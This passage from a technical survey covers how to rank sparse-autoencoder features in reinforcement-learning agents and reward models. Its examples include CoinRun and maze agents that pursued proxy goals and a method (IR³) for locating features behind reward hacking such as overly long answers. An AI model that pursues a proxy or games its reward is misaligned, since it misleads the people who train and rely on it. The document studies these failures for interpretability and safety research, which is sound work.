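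One likely reason is that a single feature usually makes up a small part of the activation vector, so ablating it changes the vector only slightly. The effect of changing a whole layer is harder to estimate. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) patched entire layers in two robot policies after changing the written instruction. The gradient estimates closely tracked the exact effects in one policy but not in the other. These policies are closer to game-playing agents than language models are, and the result is a reason to check the estimates on each new agent. Even for language models, the correlations on GPT-2-small don't establish that gradients rank features correctly, because a few features with large effects can produce a correlation near 1 while many features with smaller effects are in the wrong order.

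### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang split the error into two parts. With $\delta = c - f_i$ and $H$ for the matrix of the target's second derivatives with respect to the activation vector, the exact effect on one feature is:

$$\Delta_i = \delta\, q_i + \tfrac12\,\delta^2\, w_i^\top H w_i + \text{remainder}$$

The quadratic term measures how the slope changes along the feature's direction. A program can calculate it without building $H$ by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with $w_i$, and differentiating again, which gives the Hessian-vector product $Hw_i$. If the target is smooth enough, the remainder shrinks with the cube of the edit's size. For large edits, the method can split the path into several steps and correct each one.

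They tested this on attention heads. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small, naming the recipient | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming the recipient | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too expensive |
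| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, naming the recipient | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

The correction works well in the first two cases and poorly in the others. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error because the edits were too large for a quadratic approximation. Integrated gradients didn't improve with more points there either, and the error was still 18.5% with 35 points. Since these scores should approach the exact effects as points are added, part of the measured error probably comes from something else.

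In GPT-2-small, one head had an exact effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144, but its gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. Adding the quadratic term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Zhang and Wang also compute a warning score by dividing the size of the quadratic term by the size of the original estimate, which gave 1.32 for this head. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

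Most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the component alone therefore made the estimates worse.

This method is less promising for many game-playing agents. If the layers after the SAE use only linear operations and ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), the value estimate consists of straight pieces joined at corners. Its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the quadratic term is zero and all of the error is in the remainder. This happens with both the saturated and the inflated coin features. Integrated gradients can handle them because the path crosses the corner, which the second derivative at the starting point does not reflect.

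Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, correct the estimates without second derivatives. They noticed that on a given input, the errors of many components have the same sign. Their method sorts the components into eight groups by estimated effect, measures a small sample from each group exactly, and adds the median error to every unmeasured component's estimate. It uses the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements for the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with measuring only the components with the largest estimates for the same running time. The sample has to be representative. Using the median error of the largest estimates instead made the result worse in eight of nine settings.

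This gain matters less than it seems for a shortlist, because adding the same number to all unchecked estimates doesn't change their signed order, and both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

A second version learns a separate correction for each component from earlier inputs, which can change the ranking. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the attention heads of two language models. It reduced the error in estimated average effects by 75–79% on recalling facts, but increased it by 52% for one model on naming the recipient. They suspect selection bias, because the method had measured heads mainly on inputs where the heads' estimated effects were large. They have not tested either version on SAE features. The second would be easy to try on an agent, since the same features recur across thousands of observations, but the measured observations should be a random sample.

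### When exact ablation repairs the ranking

Gradient rankings tend to overrate features whose effect levels off early in the ablation, especially features with large activations, because ablating them is a larger edit. The rankings tend to miss saturated features, features with canceling effects, and features that keep a later unit switched off, since a small edit would not switch that unit on.

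Running exact ablations on the few hundred features with the highest gradient estimates corrects any inflated scores and the order within that shortlist. With 300 features and 1,000 observations, this takes at most 300,000 forward passes, or 30 seconds at 10,000 passes a second. Ablating the top 30 would have returned the head in GPT-2-small to seventh place. Gradients are hardly needed for zero-ablation in a small agent, because so few features are active on each observation.

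Features whose estimates are wrongly near zero still never reach the shortlist. Using varied observations helps, because a feature may be saturated on some and not on others. For example, the coin feature above has a slope of 0 at an activation of 3 but 2 at an activation of 1.5. It also makes sense to add the top features by integrated gradients to the shortlist before checking it. But checking features one at a time will wrongly remove redundant ones, so the researcher has to ablate those together.

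Kramár and colleagues suggest a way to check what a shortlist has missed. They patch random subsets of the components and compare the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. From these differences, they calculate an upper bound on the largest effect outside the shortlist, at a chosen level of confidence. The bound relies on effects roughly adding up when several components change at once, so it is least reliable for networks with a lot of redundancy.

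## What does attribution to the value estimate bring to the top?

Most of the direct evidence on this ranking comes from the CoinRun agent of Hilton and colleagues. The agent receives one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time and has no memory. Only the coin earns a reward, so the value estimate amounts to the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for the time taken. The trained agent fails on about 1 level in 200.

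Hilton and colleagues attributed the value estimate to the third of the network's five convolutional layers, because the features in the other layers were much harder to interpret. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position in an image, so its activations form a grid with several numbers, or channels, at each position (32 in this layer). They used integrated gradients with ten points on a path from zero to the actual activations, so the attributions add up to roughly the value estimate minus what it would be with every activation in the layer at zero. The estimate at zero was of the same order of magnitude as the average value estimate, so they treated positive attribution as good news about reaching the coin and negative attribution as bad news.

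### From attributions to a few features

This produces thousands of attributions per observation, which they reduced with non-negative matrix factorization. They took a few thousand observations from the agent's play and built a matrix $M$ with a row for each position in each observation and a column for each channel. The factorization approximates $M$ by a product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

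$$M \approx UD$$

Each row of $D$ is a feature, a fixed mix of channels, and $U$ contains the strength of each feature at each position. Attributions can be negative, so their positive and negative parts go in separate rows of $M$.

They also factorized the activations into 16 features. The first responded to short walls, the second to the agent's velocity (which the game paints into a corner of the image) or the left edge of the screen, the third to long walls, and the fourth to the left ends of platforms. The coin was only seventh. When they instead factorized the attributions into four features, these responded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right.

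A factorization into a few features keeps whatever contributes most to the total magnitude of the entries in $M$. Walls and platforms appear in most frames, so they make up much of that total even if they hardly affect the agent's chances. Attribution also takes into account how much each activation affects the output. For example, a platform channel with an activation of 10 and an average gradient of 0.001 has an attribution of 0.01, while a coin channel with an activation of 1 and an average gradient of 0.03 has an attribution of 0.03.

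Most of the resulting features were close to single channels, so the method works much like a ranking that picks out the most relevant channels. Ranking SAE features by attribution should have a similar effect. But an SAE learns its dictionary from activations before the ranking, so a researcher can return to the low-ranked features, whereas a factorization of attributions may never create them.

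In one frame, ten position-feature pairs accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. A list of ten is easy to inspect, but Hilton and colleagues picked this frame by hand, so attribution may be less concentrated in the average frame.

Where a feature responds in the image matters too. A coin-detecting feature in the same layer also responded strongly to the velocity display when the agent was moving right at full speed. Summing its attribution over the whole image would combine the effect of a coin with the effect of running right, and a researcher looking for CoinRun's proxy goal needs to separate the two.

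### Testing the features by removing them

To check the attributions, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that it could no longer use a chosen feature. If $v$ is the feature's direction, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

which removes the part of every activation vector that lies along $v$. This is close to deleting one channel for the whole game. They tested each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure.

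| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent hit buzzsaws about 34 times as often and had no measurable effect on its other abilities. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also increased collisions with right-moving ones, perhaps because enemies can change direction. Attribution to the value estimate therefore identified two features that affect how the agent plays, which was possible because the actor and critic share the edited layer.

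The last row shows that the ranking was incomplete. Making buzzsaws invisible raised buzzsaw failures by 31.8 percentage points, and removing the feature raised them by 12.4, or 39% as much. Repeating the procedure raised this share to only about 50% before it damaged other abilities. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

No connections skip layers in this network, so all the information about buzzsaws has to pass through the edited layer, and what remains after the edit must lie in that layer's other directions. Two of the 16 features from the activations responded to buzzsaws, and one of them also responded to platforms. A direction like that is hard to remove without affecting how the agent handles platforms.

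The same could happen with a goal. If a wall feature has the highest attribution, and the agent still runs to the end wall after that feature is removed, the agent may still be pursuing the wall, because the top feature can be correct and still account for less than half of the agent's dependence on an object.

A short list of features also covers unusual frames poorly. In one frame, the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw, and a significant part of the attribution lay outside all the features. Hilton and colleagues suggest this is because the factorization weights all frames equally, so rare ones have little influence on it. They display the leftover attribution as an extra "residual" feature.

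### Why some signs look wrong

Attribution was usually positive for coins and negative for enemies. In one frame, however, the buzzsaw feature had positive attribution at one position and negative right next to it. Hilton and colleagues' best guess is that collinearity causes such exceptions. When two things nearly always appear together, training determines their combined effect but not how the network divides it between them.

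Their example is the end of a level, which always has both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. One network could add 1 point each for the coin and the wall, another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and a third could add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. All three would make the same predictions on the training levels, but not on levels where one appears without the other.

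The wall ranks equal to the coin in the first network, below it with a negative sign in the second, and first in the third. Each attribution accurately describes how its network computes the value estimate, but a negative sign doesn't show that the agent treats the wall as a hazard. Features with negative attribution are worth keeping on the shortlist, especially if they are often active at the same time as features with positive attribution.

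### Hazards and other predictors of success

Of the four features from the attributions, two detect only hazards, one responds to right-moving enemies and to the agent itself, and one detects the coin. This mix is reasonable for a network that predicts success, but someone looking for a goal will find it among a larger number of things the agent avoids.

A skilled agent probably makes this worse, because its value estimate is usually close to the maximum, so a coin can't raise it much but a hazard can lower it a lot. When the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, the estimate rose from 95% to 98%. When it mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw, the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Two frames can't establish a general difference, but the estimate has little room to rise for any agent that nearly always succeeds. Ranking positive and negative attributions separately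 keeps hazards from displacing the coin, although collinearity will put some features on the wrong list.

The value estimate can also depend on things that the agent neither pursues nor avoids. Hilton and colleagues trained another agent on a fixed set of 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly during each level, which suggests that the agent had memorized how many steps were left. The features behind the estimate focused on irrelevant background objects. A background object that always appears ten steps before the coin can predict success very well, and it would rank high for that reason alone.

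They repeated the comparison with larger training sets. For each agent, two researchers judged whether eight features consistently focused on the same objects and had sensible attributions. On average, they considered 20% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The judgments were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. Still, the large difference suggests that this ranking is much less useful for an agent trained in a narrow environment.

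### What the critic encodes and the actor does not use

Some information is useful for predicting return but not for choosing actions. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and earns more for accepting good parts and rejecting defective ones. The agent can act well if it knows only whether the current part is defective, but it also needs to know how many parts are left to predict its return. A feature that counts the remaining parts could therefore rank first by effect on the value estimate and have no effect on any decision.

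They looked for such differences in agents trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard actor-critic algorithm. Their measure was mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The table compares the activations of separate actor and critic networks with those of a shared network. It also gives the share of the information in the agent's observations that each separate network retained.

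| Information about | Actor, compared with shared | Critic, compared with shared | Share retained by actor | Share retained by critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% | 52.3% | 88.4% |
| Future return | +37% | +41% | 90.1% | 93.7% |
| The action just taken | +23% | −48% | 99.9% | 85.6% |

The difference was even larger for information about whether two states follow each other, which fell by 96% in the actor and rose by 324% in the critic.

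The critic thus retains much more information about which level the agent is in. This fits the agent Hilton and colleagues trained on 100 levels, because a network that recognizes a level can look up how far away the end is. Features that identify levels will tend to rank high by effect on the value estimate, but they are poor candidates for a goal.

The actor retains nearly as much information about future return as the critic. Garcin and colleagues attribute the 37% increase mainly to the data. The critic's estimates influence the actor's training, which seems to lead the agent into situations that contain more information about return. The share of this information that the actor retained hardly changed, at 89.3% in the shared network and 90.1% in the separate one. Mutual information measures only what can be worked out from the activations, so it doesn't show that the actor uses any of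 this information to choose actions.

When the actor and critic are separate networks, a ranking by effect on the value estimate covers only the critic's features. A shared body, or trunk, makes the ranking more relevant to actions because both outputs can use the same feature, as the buzzsaw edit showed. But a feature that affects the value estimate still may not affect the actions. In the network of Hilton and colleagues, the value estimate and the nine action logits are different weighted sums of the same 512 numbers, so a change to those numbers can alter the value estimate and leave every logit the same.

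A shared trunk is also trained to serve both outputs. The shared PPO network retained 65.2% of the information about level identity, more than the separate actor and less than the separate critic. Some of its features therefore probably serve mainly the value estimate. A researcher can identify them by ablating each highly ranked feature and checking whether the action logits change.

A partial solution for separate networks is to add a value head to the actor's network. Garcin and colleagues also tested phasic policy gradient (PPG), which periodically trains such a head. Attribution to this head would rank the actor's own features. But the extra training changes those features, and the actor retained 75.5% of the information about level identity under PPG, compared with 52.3% under PPO. A high rank would still show only that the additional head uses the feature.

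### Reward models with a linear head

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores responses. They train the reward model on pairs of responses to give the higher score to the one people preferred. Like a critic, it outputs a single number, but the number is a score for a finished response, not a prediction of later reward.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, designed a reward model, SARM, for which attribution is exact. They trained an SAE on activations from the middle layer of a Llama-3 language model, removed all later layers, and attached a linear head to the features. They then trained the head and the layers below the SAE on human preferences, without changing the SAE's encoder. The reward is a weighted sum of feature activations:

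$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the reward by exactly $-z_i w_i$. Ablation, gradient attribution and integrated gradients from zero all give the same ranking, because the reward is linear in the SAE's features. The head uses these features directly, so there is no reconstruction error. The SAE keeps only the strongest features, 192 of 65,536 for a layer of 4,096 numbers. The formula applies only to features removed after this selection, because removing one earlier would let the next strongest take its place.

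A feature active in calculations and programming had a weight of $+8.01 \times 10^{-4}$, and one active in harmful advice had a weight of $-8.77 \times 10^{-4}$. Two others, for ethical considerations and offensive language, had weights of similar size. Because these weights are close in size, the ranking of the features on a given response depends mostly on how active each one is. The design did not reduce accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of agreement with preference judgments, and the best other model in the comparison scored 72.5.

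A feature's meaning can be unclear even when its score is exact. GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions. One of the three example texts for "ethical considerations" is a routine offer to answer further questions, so that feature may partly reward polite closing phrases. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) caution in the preprint of the same work that SAE training does not guarantee features that match human concepts.

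Attribution is less exact when researchers add an SAE to an ordinary reward model. If the SAE reconstructs the final layer, the reward is approximately

$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w_r \cdot w_i) + \text{constant}$$

where $w_r$ is the head's weight vector and $w_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. *reward-lens* implements this formula, although its developer had not yet tested it on SAE features.

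A test on whole components suggests that this kind of linear score may be unreliable for earlier layers. The score measures only a component's direct contribution to the final sum, while patching also includes its effects through later layers. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.256 in one reward model and −0.027 in another, over three pairs of responses each. In one pair, the last block of neurons had the largest linear score but almost no patching effect, while the first block had the largest patching effect. SARM avoids this problem because there are no layers between its features and its head.

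These attributions concern the reward model, but the language model trained on its scores may have learned something else. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to address this by inferring a reward from the language model's behavior. They collect responses to the same prompts from a model before and after reward training, and fit a new reward model to distinguish the later model's response from several of the earlier model's. They then train an SAE on the new reward model's last layer and split its score into feature contributions, as above.

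To find features behind reward hacking (earning a high score through a flaw in the reward), they compare each feature's average contribution on known examples of hacking, $\bar H_i$, with its usual mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They flag features that contribute positively on those examples and score above 2. For a model that had learned to write overly long answers, this method flagged 22 features, including ones for restatement and unnecessary caveats. Comparing each feature's contribution with its usual contribution keeps generally important features from filling the list.

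In tests with five known reward models, the inferred rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals. But Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that different rewards can produce the same behavior. The same ambiguity arises when a coin and a wall always appear together. Their method also needs about 100 to 500 labeled examples of hacking, so the researcher must already have some idea of the proxy. The features belong to the newly fitted network, so they may not exist in the model whose behavior it explains.

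Marks, Abdullah and colleagues instead looked inside the trained language model. They rewarded a small model for positive movie reviews and compared its autoencoder features with those of the original model. Of the 50 features they examined in the trained model, 21 had descriptions that mentioned movie reviews or opinions about movies, compared with 13 in the original. They used only movie reviews as text, which probably influenced the descriptions. They concluded that they could not show the model had internalized the reward.

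## What does attribution to actions bring to the top?

Ranking features by their effect on actions leaves out features that affect only the critic. To compute this ranking, the researcher first has to reduce the actor's logits to a single target.

### Choosing the target

The logit of the action that the agent took seems an obvious target, but it can mislead. Adding the same number $k$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels:

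$$\frac{e^{\ell_a+k}}{\sum_b e^{\ell_b+k}} = \frac{e^k\, e^{\ell_a}}{e^k \sum_b e^{\ell_b}} = \pi(a \mid s)$$

A feature can thus have a large effect on a logit but no effect on behavior. Suppose an agent can go right, go left or jump, and all three logits are equal. The table shows the effects of ablating three features.

| Feature | Change in logits (right, left, jump) | Right logit | Right minus left | Log-probability of right | KL divergence |
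|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −2, −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1, 0, 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.76 | 0.10 |
| C | 0, +1, −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.31 | 0.31 |

The right logit puts A first and C last. KL divergence, which covers all three actions, reverses that order.

The log-probability of an action removes the shared part of a change. For small edits, its change is

$$\Delta \log \pi(a) \approx \Delta \ell_a - \sum_b \pi(b)\,\Delta \ell_b$$

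which is the change in the action's own logit minus the average change in all of them, weighted by probability. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, gives a similar reason for using probabilities, which separate changes specific to the answer from shifts across the whole vocabulary. But probabilities can hide a component that pushes an answer down, since an unlikely answer's probability is near zero with or without it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also warns of this. Log-probability instead saturates when the agent is nearly certain to take the action.

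Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when targets give conflicting results. The logit difference avoids both problems, but the researcher has to choose the second action. In the table, subtracting the left logit from the right logit gives B and C the same score, although only B affects the right logit.

KL divergence needs no such choice. Its gradient is zero at the unedited run, but an agent with few actions allows a way around this. One backward pass per logit predicts how an ablation changes each of them, and for small changes the divergence is about half their variance:

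$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, \text{Var}_{a \sim \pi}(\Delta \ell_a)$$

This gives 0.11 for B and 0.33 for C, close to the exact values. The score has no sign, so it doesn't show which action a feature makes more likely.

Some agents also have several outputs for the same move. The Procgen maze agents discussed below have 15 outputs for five moves, including three for left, three for right and seven for doing nothing. Moving probability from one "right" output to another doesn't affect the game, so the researcher should sum the probabilities of equivalent outputs before choosing a target.

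### Features for the next move

Even a well-chosen attribution target covers only one step, and at most steps the action depends on the agent's immediate surroundings. A CoinRun agent jumps over a buzzsaw whether it is heading for the coin or the wall, and it moves forward in a corridor whatever lies at the end. A feature for "path open to the right" can therefore outrank the feature that sets the destination, which may affect only a few decisions per level.

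Experiments on robots show that general movement features can have a large influence. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the action expert, the part of a robot policy that produces its movements. They ranked features by their activations in three ways and zeroed the top three from each ranking, one at a time. In 11 of 12 combinations of layer and ranking, the average success rate fell from 96.4% to below 1%. Zeroing randomly chosen features lowered it by 0.7 to 23.4 percentage points, depending on the layer.

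Zeroing features that Jin and colleagues selected for one task reduced success on other tasks nearly as much, which suggests that these features serve movements common to all the tasks rather than any one task's goal. None of these rankings used attribution to actions, but it would probably put the same features near the top, since zeroing them has such large effects.

The sign of an effect can also differ from what a feature's activations suggest. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* describes tests that hold one feature at a high activation while the robot moves. In OpenVLA, a robot policy, this moved the arm in the expected direction for 12 of 14 movement concepts. In another policy, π0.5, one feature was normally active before movements along +x, but holding it high reduced the share of those movements from 36% to 6%. With random features, the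 share was 48%. The feature's gradient was also reversed, so attribution would have predicted the direction of the effect correctly, unlike a label based on when the feature is active.

### A maze agent that heads for the cheese or the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). During its training, the cheese had always been in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the top-right corner.

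A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location by looking at activations while they moved the cheese. In channel 55, for example, positive activations mark the cheese, whereas *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent in which strongly negative activations mark regions of interest.

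They then set a single activation in channel 55, out of 32,768 in the layer, to +5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels steered the agent slightly better, but moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

Redirecting the agent doesn't show whether these channels represent a goal or just the cheese's location, because an agent that wants cheese will also go to the wrong place if it is wrong about where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese at the start of a maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese, often with the same result as removing the cheese from the maze. Attribution to actions can't separate the two interpretations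 either, because the channels would have a large effect on actions in both cases.

The cheese vector worked only when subtracted, and adding it had no effect on cheese-seeking. Adding a "top-right vector", calculated from mazes with and without a path to the extreme corner, made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make this less likely. If SAE features behaved the same way, ablation would rank the cheese feature highly and miss the corner feature, although the corner is the proxy. Patching the corner feature into other mazes would be a better test.

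*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a later project on the same agent, examined the last convolutional layer instead. It compared two mazes that differed by one wall, so the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other. The ten channels with the largest effects in this comparison all seemed to represent directions, such as "up" or "down or left". The choice of mazes favored such channels, and the layer probably did too, because the network has to turn any destination into a move before its output. A researcher looking for features that represent destinations should therefore rank features in earlier layers as well.

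The direction channels still contain traces of the proxy. Channel 121 stands for "up". The project selected 1,000 forks where one path led to the cheese, another led to the corner, and this channel was highly active. With the cheese in its training region, the agent went up and the cheese was up in 99.5% of cases. With the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went up 95% of the time, but the cheese was up in only 39% of cases and the corner was up in 61%. Channel 73, for "right", had nearly the same pattern.

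Zeroing channel 121 in mazes with the cheese at the bottom right raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 52%. This confirms that the channel pushes the agent up, but not that it represents the corner, because removing any upward push should help when the cheese is at the bottom. The project's hypothesis is that many components push for different moves, some toward the cheese and some toward the corner, and that the last layers add up these pushes. Zeroing 16 important channels together changed many moves in one maze, but the agent would still have reached the cheese, so no small set of these channels decided the outcome there.

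### Scoring forks, paths and outcomes

One way to reduce the bias toward immediate movement is to score features only where the possible goals require different moves. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of the 11 cheese channels with those from another maze. At forks between the cheese and the corner, this changed the most likely action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Averaged over all open squares, the corresponding changes in action probabilities were only 1.26% and 0.88%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the channels' dependence on the cheese's location is much clearer at the forks.

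At a fork, the target can be the logit of the move toward the cheese minus the logit of the move toward the corner:

$$m = \ell_{\text{cheese}} - \ell_{\text{corner}}$$

Suppose a pure "up" feature adds 2 to the up logit whenever it is active. It raises $m$ by 2 if the cheese is up and lowers it by 2 if the corner is up, so its signed mean contribution is zero over equal numbers of both. This cancellation is useful here because it ranks the "up" feature below a cheese feature that adds 0.5 to $m$ at every fork, whereas the mean absolute effect would rank the "up" feature first. If channel 121, like the "up" feature, added 2 to the up logit, its mean contribution at the forks with the cheese outside its training region would be about −0.44, because the corner was up more often than the cheese, and it would appear to push weakly toward the corner.

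The choice of forks affects how features rank. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese, and were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when it was farther from the fork or from the corner. A cheese feature may therefore rank high at forks close to the cheese and low at distant ones, so the sample should include both. The researcher also needs candidate goals in mind, because a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split may not separate a third goal from either.

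A second remedy is to add up effects along a path. Mini and colleagues scored how likely the agent was to go directly to a square $t$ steps away by taking the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the way. Its logarithm is an average of log-probabilities:

$$\log P_{\text{path}} = \frac1t \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

For gradient attribution, this takes one backward pass per step, and the researcher then averages the feature's scores. To compare two destinations, the researcher can subtract one path's total log-probability from the other's. Steps that the paths share cancel out, leaving the fork and everything after it. But totals give more weight to longer paths, so a feature that makes every step slightly more decisive will seem to favor the more distant destination.

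Scoring whole paths should also help with agents that plan ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto goal squares. Some of its channels encode planned pushes. A high activation at a location means that the agent will push a box in that channel's direction once the box reaches that location. An activation for a push ten moves away may have little effect on the next action, so a one-step score could miss most of the plan.

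The third remedy is to let the agent play and record which object it reaches. This captures effects that build up over an episode. In the test of channel 121, for example, zeroing the channel made the agent newly reach the cheese in 15.7% of mazes and stop reaching it in 3.5%. With 1,000 mazes, the standard error of the net change is about 1.3 percentage points, so the test would not detect a feature that changes the result by only 1 point. Testing 10,000 features on those 1,000 mazes, at 50 steps per episode, takes 500 million forward passes, or about 14 hours at 10,000 passes a second. Testing a shortlist of 300 features takes 25 minutes.

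### When a movement is the proxy

In CoinRun, the actor's proxy appears to be the movement itself, so discarding movement features and looking for a destination among the rest could remove the features that represent the proxy.

Langosco and colleagues first examined the critic, using 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The value estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, whereas an actor with the same proxy as the critic should have stayed at the wall or returned to it.

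They conclude that the critic's proxy was the wall and the actor's was moving right. The evidence about the actor is slightly weaker than the 114 cases suggest. Every successful training episode had ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so the agent had never learned to stop there or turn back. An actor that had learned to approach the wall might therefore also keep running once it got there.

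Langosco and colleagues did not rank internal features, but their results suggest that a feature for the end wall should rank high by effect on this agent's value estimate. A feature for running right should rank high by effect on actions, and the wall feature might not appear in that ranking at all. Both rankings could be accurate. The action ranking is more relevant to what the agent does now, but the value ranking could indicate what further training would reinforce, because the critic's estimates influence updates to the actor.

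A feature for running right could also just be part of how the agent moves. To find out, the researcher would have to test whether the feature still pushes the agent right when the coin is on the left and both directions are open.

### Dictionaries trained to predict actions

A ranking can only include features that the dictionary contains, and ordinary SAE training may omit some that matter for actions. Jin and colleagues trained an SAE that reproduced 99.9% of the variance in one layer of OpenVLA. When they ran the policy on the reconstructed activations, its success rate fell from 68% to 0%. The other policy they studied, π0.5, succeeded at least 95% of the time in the same test, so the size of this problem depends on the network.

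Tan and colleagues included actions in the training of their SAE for the sorting game. Their loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal L = \lVert \hat h - h \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert f \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert G(f) - \ell \rVert^2$$

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and activity penalty. In the third, a linear function $G$ predicts the agent's action logits from the feature activations. The value of $\alpha$ is 0.1.

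The extra term can determine which quantities get a feature. Suppose representing either of two quantities would reduce the reconstruction error by 1 but add 1.2 to the activity penalty. An ordinary SAE would represent neither. If representing the first also reduces the squared error in the logits by 5, the extra term raises its total benefit by 0.5 to 1.5. This exceeds the penalty, so the SAE represents the first quantity and still omits the second.

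This probably favors features for immediate movements over features for destinations. "Path open to the right" can predict the right logit by itself, but the cheese's location can't, because the correct move also depends on the walls and a linear function can't combine the two unless some feature already does. The destination also affects few steps outside forks, while the loss averages over all recorded decisions. The third term doesn't favor features that matter only to the critic.

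Another drawback of squared error on raw logits is that it rewards the SAE for predicting shifts shared by all logits, like the one feature A causes. Subtracting each state's mean logit before training would remove this incentive.

Tan and colleagues' results are consistent with a bias toward actions. For each concept, they selected features that were at least 80% precise, meaning the concept was present in at least 80% of the decisions where the feature was active. The four buckets are part of the agent's action, and whenever the agent chose one, at least one of the features selected for it was active. For the four shapes, this was true in 78.5% of the decisions where the shape was present. But the bucket features were less precise as a group. When any feature selected for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for shapes.

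The third term may not be the cause of the difference in coverage, since the network's activations could already represent buckets more clearly. Tan and colleagues did not train a comparison SAE without this term. Training one with $\alpha = 0$ on the same activations, and ranking both dictionaries by the same action target, would show how many of the top features depend on the term.

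## What does correlation with reward bring to the top?

Ranking features by correlation with reward requires neither edits to the network nor gradients. A researcher records the agent's play, stores each feature's activation $f_i$ and a target $y$, and computes the Pearson correlation between them:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(f_i, y)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(f_i)\,\text{Var}(y)}}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. Spearman correlation, a common alternative, uses only the rank order of the values, so a few very large activations matter less. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ranking the SAE features of language-model agents by their Spearman correlation with a target, usually the training step, to find behaviors that change during training. The ranking counts activations only in the agents' own output, excluding messages from the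 environment, which might contain the outcome.

### Reward, return, TD error and success

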